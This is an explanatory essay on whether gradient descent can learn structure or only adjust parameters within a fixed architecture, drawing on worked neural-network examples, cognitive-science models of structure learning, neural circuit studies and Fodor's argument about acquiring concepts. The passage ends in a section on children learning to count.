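# Can Gradient-Based Learning Acquire Structure, or Only Adjust Parameters Within a Fixed Architecture?

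## What counts as structure and what counts as a parameter

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection has an adjustable number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Engineers normally choose the units and their possible connections first, then use an automatic procedure called gradient descent to set the weights from examples. Image classifiers, game-playing programs and the large language models behind chatbots all get most of their abilities this way.

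People have argued since at least the 1980s about what gradient-based learning can acquire. Some hold that it only tunes numbers inside a structure supplied by someone else. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, recalls a version of this complaint from cognitive science. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn contrasted learning by "adjusting parameters" with learning by "theory construction", in which the learner frames hypotheses and checks them against evidence. Psychologists and philosophers care because the answer bears on whether neural networks could be a model of human learning at all. Critics in computer science make a related criticism. François Chollet, in the *Future of AI* chapter of *Deep Learning with Python*, describes trained networks as curves fitted to data and argues that most programs cannot be represented that way.

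This question matters to forecasters because if gradient descent cannot find a missing mechanism, the next ability has to wait for a human designer. It also matters to researchers who inspect trained systems, who need to know whether there is anything orderly inside to find. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk introducing the field that tries to reverse-engineer networks, Nanda (2024) says the field's core hypothesis is that models learn algorithms a human can understand.

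### Networks, weights and gradient steps

A single unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight on that connection, sums the products, adds an adjustable bias, and puts the total through a fixed function. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the simplest common choice, the rectified linear unit, relu(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns everything else into zero. The function must be nonlinear because a linear function of a linear function is still linear, so a stack of linear layers could do no more than one layer.

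Units are arranged in layers, and those between the input and the output are called hidden layers. A training example gives only an input and the output it should produce, so training has to determine what the hidden units do. In a fully connected layer, every unit receives a number from every unit in the previous layer.

A parameter is any number that training adjusts. Parameters include weights and biases, though people often say "weights" for both. The architecture stays fixed, and it includes the number of units and layers, the possible connections, and the operations the units perform. It can also include rules about the weights, such as weight-tying, which requires several parts of a network to keep identical weights. Edge's *Differentiable Programming*, an essay on what sets modern networks apart from older ones, highlights weight-tying and compares the shared part to a function that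 a programmer writes once and calls in many places.

Training begins with random weights and a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs fall from the correct ones. Gradient descent then repeats one update for every parameter w:

new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss, and the gradient ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight w rises with everything else held fixed. The learning rate η is a small positive number that scales the step. If raising a weight would increase the loss, the gradient is positive and the rule lowers the weight. Backpropagation computes all the gradients in one backward pass through the network, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) reduces computation by estimating them from a sample of the data.

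With a small enough learning rate, each full-gradient step reduces the error. However, *A Structural Approach to the Design of Domain Specific Neural Network Architectures* (2023) explains that gradient descent always moves in the best local direction, so it may settle in a local minimum with higher error than a more distant point.

The gradient descent update rule never adds a unit or a layer, so in that literal sense it only adjusts parameters. As Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) note in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, if engineers fix the architecture before training starts, training cannot improve it. The rule fully specifies how the weights change, but it doesn't explain what the trained weights do. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns against confusing knowledge of the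 training process with knowledge of the trained system. It says that experts know a great deal about how an AI system grows and very little about the inner workings of the result.

### One network worked through

Exclusive-or takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit of the kind then in use cannot compute it, because no straight line separates the two cases that should give 1 from the two that should give 0. The textbook *Deep Learning* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016) shows that the best a purely linear model can do is output one half for every input.

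Their solution adds a hidden layer of two units:

y = relu(x₁ + x₂) − 2 relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

| x₁, x₂ | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

The first hidden unit counts the ones in the input. The second computes how far the count exceeds one, and the output layer subtracts twice that excess from the count.

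Changing the −2 to −1 makes the outputs 0, 1, 1, 1, which is ordinary "or". Suppose the network starts there and training adjusts only this weight, v, with the mean squared error over the four inputs as the loss. Three of the outputs are already right for exclusive-or. On the input (1, 1) the network outputs 2 + v, which should be 0, so the loss is (2 + v)²/4 and its gradient is (2 + v)/2. At v = −1 the gradient is 0.5, so a learning rate of 0.5 moves the weight to −1.25, and every further step closes a quarter of the remaining distance to −2. After the third step the output on (1, 1) is about 0.42, which rounds to 0, so the rounded outputs switch abruptly from "or" to exclusive-or even though the weight changes gradually.

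No connection appeared or vanished in that example. To see wiring change, put the same network inside a wider one with a third hidden unit:

y = relu(x₁ + x₂) − 2 relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0 × relu(0 × x₁ + 0 × x₂)

The wider network gives the same output as the narrower one for every input, because a connection with weight zero carries nothing. A diagram of the wider architecture would show nine connections, six into the hidden layer and three out of it, but the network behaves exactly as if three of them were missing. Each of the nine weights can be zero or nonzero, so this one fixed architecture contains 2⁹ = 512 wiring patterns, many of them useless or duplicates of one another. Changing the weights is enough to move between patterns. For example, setting the three output weights to 0, 1 and 0 makes the network compute "and" and disconnects the counting unit.

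Researchers already treat a zero weight as an absent connection. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defines a connection as a nonzero entry in a weight matrix, and studies small transformers, the architecture behind large language models, trained with most weights forced to zero. Han and colleagues instead removed connections after training. They trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, in the normal way, deleted every connection whose weight was below a threshold, and retrained the rest. This cut the network from 61 million parameters to 6.7 million without losing accuracy. In a smaller network for handwritten digits, the surviving input connections clustered on the middle of the image, where the digits are. Nobody had designed that wiring in advance, although the connections were removed by applying a threshold that people chose, not by gradient descent.

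Setting weights to zero can remove connections that an architecture allows, but no setting of the weights can add a fourth hidden unit to a network with three. A zero weight can also be hard to undo. The gradient on a weight leaving a unit is proportional to that unit's output, and the gradient on a weight entering it is proportional to the weights leaving it. When all of these are zero, as they are for the third unit above, every gradient is zero too, and plain gradient descent will never bring the unit into use. If the incoming weights are nonzero and only the outgoing one is zero, training can open the connection whenever that would reduce the error.

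### Wiring, procedure and symbol

So far, "structure" has mostly meant wiring, that is, which units connect to which, regardless of how strong the connections are. Two other senses are also common in the debate, and people who disagree about whether networks learn structure often mean different things by the word.

Algorithmic structure is the procedure that a trained network carries out, described as steps and reusable parts. It can differ where the wiring does not. Another pair of hidden units also solves exclusive-or:

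y = relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁)

This network computes the distance between the two inputs. It has the same connections as the first one and agrees with it on all four cases, but it computes a different function. For the input (½, ½), which is outside the training set, the counting network gives 1 and the distance network gives 0. The four examples do not determine which of the two a learner should end up with. Whatever makes training favour one over the other is its inductive bias. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the solution gradient descent reaches here depends on the initial weights, and that in practice it would usually be messier than either formula.

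Symbolic structure is more demanding. It requires representations made of elements that occupy roles, so that "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" share their parts but differ in who did what. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), took this to be the main difference between the classical theories of mind they defended and the neural-network theories they attacked. Both sides accept that minds represent things, but only the classical theories are committed to representations that combine in this way. The counting network has wiring and an algorithm but no symbolic structure. Its hidden layer has the same values, 1 and 0, for the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it does not preserve which input was on. Discarding that information lets the network solve exclusive-or, but a network that treated the two sentences about the dog and the man the same way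 could not represent who bit whom.

### Fixed hardware, changing program

In the 1930s Alan Turing described a machine with a fixed table of rules that could imitate any other machine of its kind if given a coded description of that machine on its input tape. Ordinary computers work on the same principle, keeping instructions and data in one memory. Closing a chess program and opening a word processor does not alter any circuits. The switch can correctly be described either as a change in data alone, as an engineer studying the chip would see it, or as the replacement of one intricate structure with another, as a programmer would.

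*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares a neural network's parameters to a compiled program and its architecture to the machine that runs it. If this comparison holds, the fact that gradient descent only changes numbers does little to settle whether it can learn structure, since installing software also only changes numbers. Parameters at one level of description can be structure at the next level up.

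But the comparison shows only what is possible. A linear model has parameters too, but no setting of them computes exclusive-or, so the machine has to be expressive enough before its data can act as a program. A universal machine can also run for as long as a problem needs, whereas a plain layered network performs a fixed number of steps, which limits the programs it can represent. The network does have the advantage that a small change to a weight shifts the output only a little, while flipping a digit in a compiled program will probably make it crash. *Magna Alta Doctrina*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that a connection in a binary circuit is either present or absent, and that replacing it with a weighted one lets gradient descent move smoothly from one circuit to another.

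### Four questions in place of one

Whether gradient descent can acquire structure is therefore really four questions, and a yes to one is compatible with a no to the next.

A structure is expressible if some setting of the weights implements it. A linear model cannot express exclusive-or, but a network with two hidden units can.

The counting solution has zero error, so gradient descent could reach it, but with a hidden layer there is no general guarantee that it will. Chollet argues that for most tasks, either no network of reasonable size exists that solves the task, or one exists but training cannot find it. These two possibilities require quite different evidence.

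Building structure into a network, rather than leaving it to be learned, can affect how much data and compute training needs. A convolutional network, the classic design for images, applies the same small set of weights to every patch of the picture. A fully connected layer could do the same by setting most of its weights to zero and making the rest match across patches, but Rothschild maintains that building the constraint in made training for vision feasible. *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, a forecasting essay, similarly suggests that a given architecture may be able to do some kinds of processing only very inefficiently. Its example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, which looks ahead through possible moves because engineers programmed that search by hand. This example shows that the engineers found programming the search worthwhile, but not what a longer training run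 might have learned.

Finally, training may find a structure that is poorly organised. Suppose we split the excess-measuring unit in the three-unit network into two identical copies, each with an output weight of −1 instead of the original's −2. The new network gives the same output for every possible input, but it performs one step of the procedure in two places, so moving the bend from 1 to 2 takes two matching bias changes instead of one. Both networks have the same loss, so the examples alone do not favour the tidier one.

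## The case that structure matters more than parameters in minds and brains

Many cognitive scientists and neuroscientists think that a learner's structure explains more of what it can do than the values of its parameters. In its strongest form, the claim is that the right structure provides most of a learner's ability before any tuning starts. Someone who already sorts animals into a family tree can learn about a new species from one or two facts, and a well-wired circuit will work whether its individual connections are strong or weak. A method that only adjusts connection strengths would then be adjusting the part that matters less.

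### Choosing a form and fitting the numbers

Gershman's (2018) tutorial on structure learning introduces the distinction with the example of Marco Polo, who came across a rhinoceros and had to decide whether it was a funny-looking unicorn. He could broaden his idea of what unicorns look like, which is parameter learning, or conclude that the world contains another kind of animal, which is structure learning.

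Tenenbaum, Kemp and colleagues (2011) argue in *How to Grow a Mind* that people learn so much from so little data that they must bring structure to the problem. A two-year-old can use the word "horse" correctly after a few examples, even though the same examples fit "animal" or "any horse except a Clydesdale". With 16 objects in view, a new word could refer to any of 2¹⁶ = 65,536 groups, but a child who assumes that words name the branches of a binary tree over those objects has only 15 to consider. Similarly, 16 medical conditions could cause one another in about 10⁴⁶ different patterns, but a doctor who knows which six are diseases and which ten are symptoms, and assumes that diseases cause symptoms, has only about 10¹⁸ to consider. These assumptions help only if the truth is among the possibilities they allow, or close to one of them.

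In *The discovery of structural form* (2008), Charles Kemp and Joshua Tenenbaum built a program that works out from data whether a tree is the right assumption. Its input is a table D, for instance of animals and their features. The program scores graphs S that place the animals at points joined by links, so that animals close together in the graph tend to share features. Each graph belongs to a form F, such as a tree, a chain or a ring, and each form is a simple rule for growing graphs. The program searches for the form and graph that are jointly most probable given the data:

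P(S, F | D) ∝ P(D | S) × P(S | F) × P(F)

Here P(F) is how plausible the form is before seeing the data, P(S | F) is how readily the form's growth rule produces this graph, and P(D | S) is how well the graph predicts the data. The same program put animals in a tree, US Supreme Court justices on a line from the political left to the right, colours in a ring, and cities on a cylinder whose dimensions resemble latitude and longitude.

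### Ten tosses of a coin

A graph's links have lengths, which are ordinary adjustable numbers, and P(D | S) has to score the graph without knowing them in advance. Writing θ for all the adjustable numbers of a structure, the rule is:

P(D | S) = ∫ P(D | θ, S) P(θ | S) dθ

The integral averages the probability of the data over every possible setting of the numbers, giving more weight to settings that were more plausible beforehand.

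Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times and writes down the heads and tails in order. One structure is a fair coin, which has no adjustable parameters and gives every sequence a probability of (½)¹⁰ = 1/1024. The other is a coin of unknown bias, with one parameter θ, the probability of heads, and every value from 0 to 1 equally plausible. Under this second structure, the probability of a sequence with k heads is the integral of θᵏ(1 − θ)¹⁰⁻ᵏ from 0 to 1, which is k!(10 − k)!/11!.

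| Heads in ten tosses | Fair coin | Coin of unknown bias | Better supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/1024 | 1/2772 | Fair, by 2.7 to 1 |
| 7 | 1/1024 | 1/1320 | Fair, by 1.3 to 1 |
| 8 | 1/1024 | 1/495 | Unknown bias, by 2.1 to 1 |
| 9 | 1/1024 | 1/110 | Unknown bias, by 9.3 to 1 |

If we compared only the best fits, the fair coin could never win. With five heads in ten flips, the best bias is ½, which gives the sequence the same probability as the fair coin, 1/1024. With nine heads, the best bias is 0.9, which gives about 1/26. Averaging over the biases lets the fair coin win in the first case, because most of the biases that the flexible structure allows would make five heads out of ten unlikely. Tenenbaum and colleagues call this an automatic Occam's razor, since it favors extra structure only when that structure predicts the data better.

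Ordinary gradient descent ends with one setting of the weights, so its final training error is more like the best fit than the average. Any preference it has for simpler structure must come from somewhere else. Parameters still matter in the calculation, though. If we had assumed that nearly all coins have a bias close to ½, the coin of unknown bias would have scored almost 1/1024 for five heads, so the comparison between the two structures depends on what we assumed about the parameter values.

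### Learning the general pattern first

Learning a general pattern can take less data than learning the details beneath it. Tenenbaum and colleagues describe an experiment with simulated patients and the 16 medical conditions above, in which a program must learn which conditions cause which. A program that inferred each causal link separately found almost none of the true network from 20 patients, still reported false links with 80, and needed about 1,000 to recover the network perfectly. A second program could also sort the conditions into classes and learn which classes cause which. It discovered the division into diseases and symptoms from 20 patients and nearly the whole network from 80, without being told how many classes to look for. Every link is evidence about the class pattern, so that evidence accumulates faster than evidence about any single link.

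People also seem to reuse general patterns. *Transferring structural knowledge across cognitive maps in humans and models* (2020) extended Kemp and Tenenbaum's model to tasks whose states formed either a hexagonal grid or a set of tightly connected communities. It found that people infer which form a task has and apply that knowledge to new tasks.

Kemp and Tenenbaum, however, gave their program each form in advance, so it only had to choose among them. Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum (2016) raised this objection and instead used a much broader space of graphs with a preference for few links. Their model still starts with an inductive bias, but a far less specific one than a set of predefined forms such as trees.

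It is also hard to draw conclusions about neural networks from this work. These models describe the problem a mind solves and the representations it uses, but not much about how the brain implements them. According to Tenenbaum and colleagues, the biggest remaining obstacle is explaining how neural circuits could represent structured symbolic knowledge. If a brain contains a family tree of animals, it stores that tree in neurons and synapses. The success of a tree model is therefore a reason to expect a good weight-based learner to end up with something that behaves like a tree.

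### Different circuits, one rhythm

Neuroscientists can examine small neural circuits directly. In crabs and lobsters, a cluster of neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion drives the muscles of the stomach. In one of its outputs, the pyloric rhythm, three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a three-cell version of this circuit with seven synapses. They ran all 20,250,000 combinations of five or six strengths for each synapse and five or six versions of each cell. The versions differed in how easily various electrical currents cross the cell membrane. About 20% of the combinations produced bursts in the right order, and 452,516 (2.2% of the total) also matched recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 measures such as the length of each burst. Among these circuits, six of the seven synapses took every tested strength from zero to the maximum.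 The paper shows two circuits with nearly identical rhythms in which every plotted value differs by a factor of at least three.

This result only partly supports the view that parameters matter little, though it is often cited as evidence for it. Nearly 98% of the combinations failed. One synapse had to be weak, exceeding 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the successful circuits, on a scale that ran to 100. Circuits with identical synapses but different cells also produced very different rhythms. Some synapses had zero strength, so the successful circuits differed in wiring too. They shared a workable balance among many values, not a particular wiring diagram or set of numbers.

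Fournier, Alonso and Marder returned to this circuit in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*. They generated 100 models with similar rhythms but widely different parameters, then changed the parameters at random by up to 100%. In every model, the rhythm survived changes to the strengths of the synapses, the counterpart of an artificial network's weights, better than changes to the cells' own membrane currents. All the synapses in this circuit are inhibitory, and the researchers warn that circuits dominated by excitation may behave differently.

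### What a wiring diagram leaves open

The fruit fly allows a more direct test of how much wiring explains, because anatomists have mapped the connections in its visual system, producing what is called a connectome. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes an artificial network with the same wiring, made up of 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Neurons of one type share their properties, which left only 734 numbers to set, where a network without the map would have needed well over a million. The researchers set those numbers by gradient descent, training the network to estimate motion in film clips, and used no neural recordings from flies in training.

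They trained 50 copies of the network and compared the best ones with the results of 26 earlier studies. Taken together, the copies correctly predicted whether a cell prefers light coming on or going off for all 32 cell types whose preference is known from experiments, and they identified T4 and T5 cells as detectors of motion direction.

Training was essential to this success. Networks with the real wiring but random values for the 734 numbers still predicted the preference for light or dark, but did poorly on the direction of motion. The cell-by-cell map mattered too, since trained networks given only which types of cell connect also made poor predictions. The map included the strengths and signs of connections, which in an artificial network are properties of the weights. The researchers used the number of synapses between two cells as a measure of relative strength, and gene-expression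 data to determine whether each connection excites or inhibits. Without these signs, the networks could not reliably predict the preference for light or dark.

Even the full map and training together did not determine how every cell type behaves. For a cell type called T4c, which detects upward motion in real flies, some of the 50 copies predicted a preference for upward motion, some for downward, and some no preference. Their average errors on the training task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the copies with the correct prediction performed only slightly better. In a theoretical study of the same problem, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar (2025) found that a known wiring diagram often leaves a network's activity undetermined, and that recordings from a small subset of its neurons can resolve this. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial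 and Cortical Neural Activities* reviews this theory alongside networks that take their starting weights and spatial layout from a map of mouse visual cortex. Those networks outperformed unconstrained ones on decision-making tasks, but there the anatomy was a starting point for learning.

Wiring is most informative when it is sparse. Lappalainen and colleagues trained artificial networks to read handwritten digits, then trained copies that shared the original's wiring but not its weights. When the original used 10% of the possible connections, the median correlation between the activity of matching neurons was 0.85. At 80%, it fell to 0.38. Adding a rough estimate of the connection strengths raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density. In the fully connected layers of an ordinary artificial network, every possible connection is present, so the wiring diagram gives no clue to what the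 network does.

Researchers can sometimes infer what neurons do from a sparse map of their connections, without training anything. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used the fly's connections to predict that six cell types belong to a circuit for seeing shapes and signal the local orientation of a stimulus. He offered these predictions for experiments to test.

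### A genome too small to list the connections

Many animals can do a great deal before they have had time to learn. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that these abilities come from wiring that evolution selected over hundreds of millions of years and the genome specifies. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, few enough for its genome to encode every connection.

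The human genome is too small to list every connection in the brain. The brain has roughly 90 billion neurons and 150 trillion synapses. Naming one neuron out of 90 billion takes about 36 bits, so listing a target for each synapse would take more than 5 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits, which is some 900,000 times too few. It has to contain compact rules for growing a brain instead, and Zador calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck.

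In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Zador and colleagues imitated the constraint by compressing the weights of several standard artificial networks by orders of magnitude. Networks rebuilt from the compressed descriptions could perform almost as well as fully trained ones before any learning of their own. The researchers suggest that the compression favours simple circuit patterns that a brain can reuse and adapt.

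This is good evidence that innate ability depends on regularity, but it doesn't favour the view that which neurons connect matters more than how strongly they connect. Zador's definition of wiring includes both, and the 2024 experiment compressed a table of weights. In their account, evolution is an outer learning process and the animal's own experience an inner one, so the structure an animal is born with was itself learned by a slower process.

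### Networks that work without trained weights

The best evidence from machines for the strong claim comes from Gaier and Ha's *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks* (2019), which describes a search for wiring that solves a task almost regardless of its weights. The search starts with a population of tiny networks that have no hidden units and only some of the possible connections. It changes them at random by inserting a unit, adding a connection, or swapping a unit's function for another, such as a sine or a step. It tests each network on the task with six different weights between −2 and 2, giving every connection the same weight each time. Networks that score well on average with few connections produce the next generation.

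They tried this on three tasks: swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart, walking on two legs, and driving a car around a track. The table gives the average score over 100 trials for the evolved networks and for networks with a standard architecture.

| Task | Network | Separate random weights | One random shared weight | Best shared weight | Separately trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
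| Pole | Evolved | 57 | 515 | 723 | 932 |
| Pole | Standard | 21 | 7 | 8 | 918 |
| Walking | Evolved | −46 | 51 | 261 | 332 |
| Walking | Standard | −129 | −107 | −35 | 347 |
| Driving | Evolved | −69 | 375 | 608 | 893 |
| Driving | Standard | −82 | −85 | −37 | 906 |

The evolved networks can do the tasks when all their connections share a single weight, while standard networks can't. The network that balances a pole on a cart works this way because some of its units reverse the sign of the cart's position, so it pushes the cart back toward the centre. Changing the shared weight mostly alters how hard it pushes. On handwritten digits, an evolved network averaged 82% accuracy with a random shared weight and 91.9% with the best one, about the same as a linear model with thousands of trained weights (91.6%). Training the evolved network's weights separately raised its accuracy to 94.2%, still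 well below the 99.3% that a small convolutional network achieves.

The first and last columns of the table give the strong claim less support. When each connection gets its own random weight, the evolved networks' pole score drops from 515 to 57, and they fail at all three tasks. Gaier and Ha explain that the size of the weights matters little but their consistency, especially in sign, matters a great deal. (*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), by contrast, picks a subnetwork to suit one particular set of frozen random weights.) Once every weight is trained, the standard networks do about as well as the evolved ones, and slightly better at walking and driving.

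Finding the evolved wiring also took a long process of trial and error. For the digits, the search ran a population of 960 networks for 4,096 generations and scored them on the training images. This process put information about the task into the connections instead of the weights.

### The same bias from the starting weights

If wiring can do work that weights normally do, weights may also be able to do the work of wiring. Researchers can test this with meta-learning, in which they train a network's starting weights on many related tasks so that it learns a new one quickly. The network takes one gradient step on a new task's examples, with a separate step size for each weight. An outer round of training adjusts the starting weights and step sizes so that, after that step, the network does well on further examples of the same task, on average across many tasks.

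In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained 430 models this way. They compared fully connected networks, convolutional networks, transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads its input in sequence. In one task, the network sees five examples of each of 20 handwritten characters from unfamiliar alphabets and then has to recognise new examples. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

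| Architecture | Random start, 200 steps | Learned start, 1 step | Learned start from ancient alphabets only, 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| Convolutional | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |

With random starting weights, the convolutional network was far ahead, as expected of an architecture designed for images. With learned starting weights, the transformer nearly caught up, and the fully connected network did better than the convolutional network had with random ones. On a simpler task, learning rules such as "red and not square", the differences between architectures almost vanished. The outer training also learned the step sizes, so the starting weights do not account for all of the improvement. But Bencomo and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by McCoy and colleagues, in which a network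 with learned starting weights picked up new linguistic rules from 100 examples, while the same architecture needed about 20,000 from a random start.

This rules out the version of the claim that requires a learner's useful assumptions to be in its wiring, because starting weights are parameters and here gradient descent found them. The argument from sparse data still holds. A learner that sees few examples needs strong assumptions that suit its subject, and once it has them, the exact values of many individual parameters matter much less. Those assumptions can be an explicit tree, a sparse circuit or a set of starting weights.

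Architecture still has an advantage when the new task is unlike the old ones. In the table's last column, where the outer training used only ancient alphabets, the transformer lost more than a third of its accuracy and the convolutional network about a twentieth. In another experiment by Bencomo and colleagues, every architecture failed badly when trained on remainders after division by numbers from 1 to 20 and tested on division by 21 to 40. A learned starting point depends on the tasks that produced it, whereas a convolutional network's weight-tying is built in regardless of its training tasks.

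## The argument that a fixed learner cannot acquire new concepts

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that no learner can get beyond the conceptual resources it starts with. He argued this in 1975, both in his book *The Language of Thought* and at a debate between Jean Piaget and Noam Chomsky at Royaumont, near Paris. Piaget, a psychologist, held that children build increasingly powerful mental structures as they develop, while Chomsky, a linguist, held that much of the structure is innate. Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini edited the record of the debate, *Language and Learning*, in which Fodor's session is titled "On the Impossibility of Acquiring 'More Powerful' Structures".

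### Flurg

Laurence and Margolis (2002), in *Radical Concept Nativism*, illustrate the argument with a card-sorting experiment. People guess whether each card is "flurg", and the experimenter tells them whether they are right. Someone might first suspect that flurg means circular, learn that a card with a red circle isn't flurg, and eventually settle on green. But to test the idea that flurg means green, they must already be able to think about green, so they have learned a word for a concept they already had.

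Fodor's 1975 argument generalises from cases like this:

1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about what it applies to and testing them against evidence.
2. A learner can test a hypothesis only if it can already express it.
3. A learner expresses hypotheses by combining the basic concepts it already has.
4. Therefore learning cannot produce a concept that the learner's existing ones could not already express.

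In *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, Rule and Piantadosi (2025) compare this to a programming language, because no program written in Python will let Python express something it could not express before.

Fodor went further in 1981, arguing that nearly all concepts with a single-word name are basic and therefore unlearned. Adults know at least 60,000 words, so by Laurence and Margolis's estimate they would need at least 60,000 innate concepts, including CARBURETOR. The philosopher Hilary Putnam replied that evolution could not have foreseen carburetors. Laurence and Margolis object that Putnam rejects the conclusion without identifying the mistake in the argument. Fodor wrote that he was not convinced.

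By 2005 Fodor thought even the claim about basic concepts was unnecessary. At a Cognitive Science Society symposium that year, *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition*, he argued that anyone who can think about unmarried men already has the concept BACHELOR, so nobody can learn it by testing whether bachelors are unmarried men. He added that an unlearned concept need not be innate, because experience might trigger it without hypothesis testing, as when a young bird imprints on its mother.

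### The same argument about a network

Rule and Piantadosi extend the argument to neural networks. The architecture fixes a hypothesis space, each setting of the weights is one hypothesis, and training picks a setting. The exclusive-or network with two hidden units has nine adjustable numbers (six weights and three biases), so training moves a point around a nine-dimensional space. Some points in that space compute exclusive-or, and they existed before training began. A linear model's space has no such point, so it could not learn exclusive-or from any number of examples.

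Applied to a fixed architecture, the conclusion is correct, but it concerns only what the network can express, not what training can reach.

### Whether learning has to test hypotheses

People learn to shoot free throws and to avoid foods that made them ill, and neither seems to involve forming a hypothesis. Fodor replied that learning a concept has to differ from acquiring one through a blow to the head. In learning, the evidence bears on what the learner acquires, and he thought only hypothesis testing could explain that connection.

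Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, give a counterexample. A dancer who missed a class watches the others perform a routine of eight moves and tries to describe the whole sequence to herself. She keeps watching and correcting her description until only one move is missing. Then she sees the dancers "cast up" just before the final turn, and she knows she has the full routine. All her evidence came before she first put the complete sequence together, so she did not need the finished concept to learn it. If she were less sure and watched once more to check, Fodor could say that she was testing a concept she already had. Margolis and Laurence reply that she had learned the concept by the time she put it together, and that the extra viewing only confirmed that it fitted the dance.

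Gradient descent works in a similar way. In the earlier example, training moved one weight from −1 towards −2, turning "or" into exclusive-or. Each step used the current weight and the network's current errors, but not the number −2. The examples determined the direction of every step, so the change was unlike one caused by a blow to the head, yet the network never evaluated exclusive-or before it could compute it. This undermines the claim that evidence can guide a learner only towards something it has already formulated. But every weight along the way was in the original space, so the limit on what a fixed architecture can express remains.

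### Whether concepts have parts

Fodor's 1981 claim that most concepts are basic rested largely on failed attempts to define them. The verb "paint", for example, can't just mean to cover a surface with paint, because an exploding paint factory can cover the spectators without painting them. Requiring an agent who covers the surface intentionally doesn't fix the definition, since Michelangelo intentionally covered the Sistine Chapel's ceiling with paint, but he painted a picture on the ceiling, not the ceiling itself.

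Rule and Piantadosi accept that such definitions usually fail, but point out that a concept's parts need not be other concepts. A letter stored in a computer is made of bits, which are not letters. A network's basic elements are units and weights, so the difficulty of defining "paint" is no reason to doubt that a network could assemble the concept. The developmental psychologist Jean Mandler suggested at the 2005 symposium that infants start with about 16 spatial primitives, such as paths, contact and containers. A baby might then first think of an animal as something that starts moving by itself, moves rhythmically, and responds to other things from a distance.

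This answers the 1981 argument but not the later one, which applies to concepts whether or not they have parts.

### What the typewriter has not typed

Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, answers the later argument by separating two senses of having a hypothesis. A learner's latent hypothesis space is everything it could represent, while its explicit hypothesis space contains only the hypotheses it has formed and can compare, test or use. Her analogy is an English typewriter with endless paper. *The Tempest* is in its latent space and a poem in Russian is not, but nobody can read or edit *The Tempest* until someone has typed it. In this sense Fodor's point is "true but trivial". The brain must be able to represent any concept it acquires, but that doesn't mean the person already had the concept.

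A network in training has one explicit hypothesis, its current weights. Its other possible weight settings are latent hypotheses, and making one of them explicit takes information. Similarly, specifying a particular 1,000-character page on a typewriter with 64 keys takes 6,000 yes-or-no choices, and the typewriter determines none of them. In a learner, the data and the inductive bias must determine which hypothesis becomes explicit.

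Perfors also shows why every learner needs a latent space. Suppose some process could add entirely new hypotheses to that space. If we could describe the process by rules, everything the rules could add would form a larger latent space, fixed in advance. If we could not, the additions would be arbitrary and would hardly count as learning. She concludes that researchers should ask how large a learner's latent space is and how strongly the learner prefers some parts of it over others.

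Rule and Piantadosi argue that human minds, like Alan Turing's universal machine, can in principle carry out any computation. If they are right, Fodor's conclusion holds for people but does not rule out any concept, because no richer system exists. Turing considered a version of the puzzle in 1950, when he asked how a learning machine could change if fixed rules determined everything it did. He answered that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules, and the fixed ones stay the same.

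Real learners have limited time and memory, so they can still gain expressive power in practice. Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols at once, so it cannot form a concept with six parts. If it groups the parts into two sets of three and names each set, the same concept takes only two symbols. Fodor accepted that relaxing such limits could allow new thoughts, but considered this theoretically uninteresting. A layered network is not universal, so its theoretical limits matter too.

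### Learning to count

The psychologist Susan Carey has proposed that children acquire new number concepts through a process she calls bootstrapping. They first learn "one, two, three, four" as a list of words with little meaning. They then connect the first few words to their representations of small sets of objects, and extend the pattern to the rest of the list. The resulting concept goes beyond any number concept they started with.

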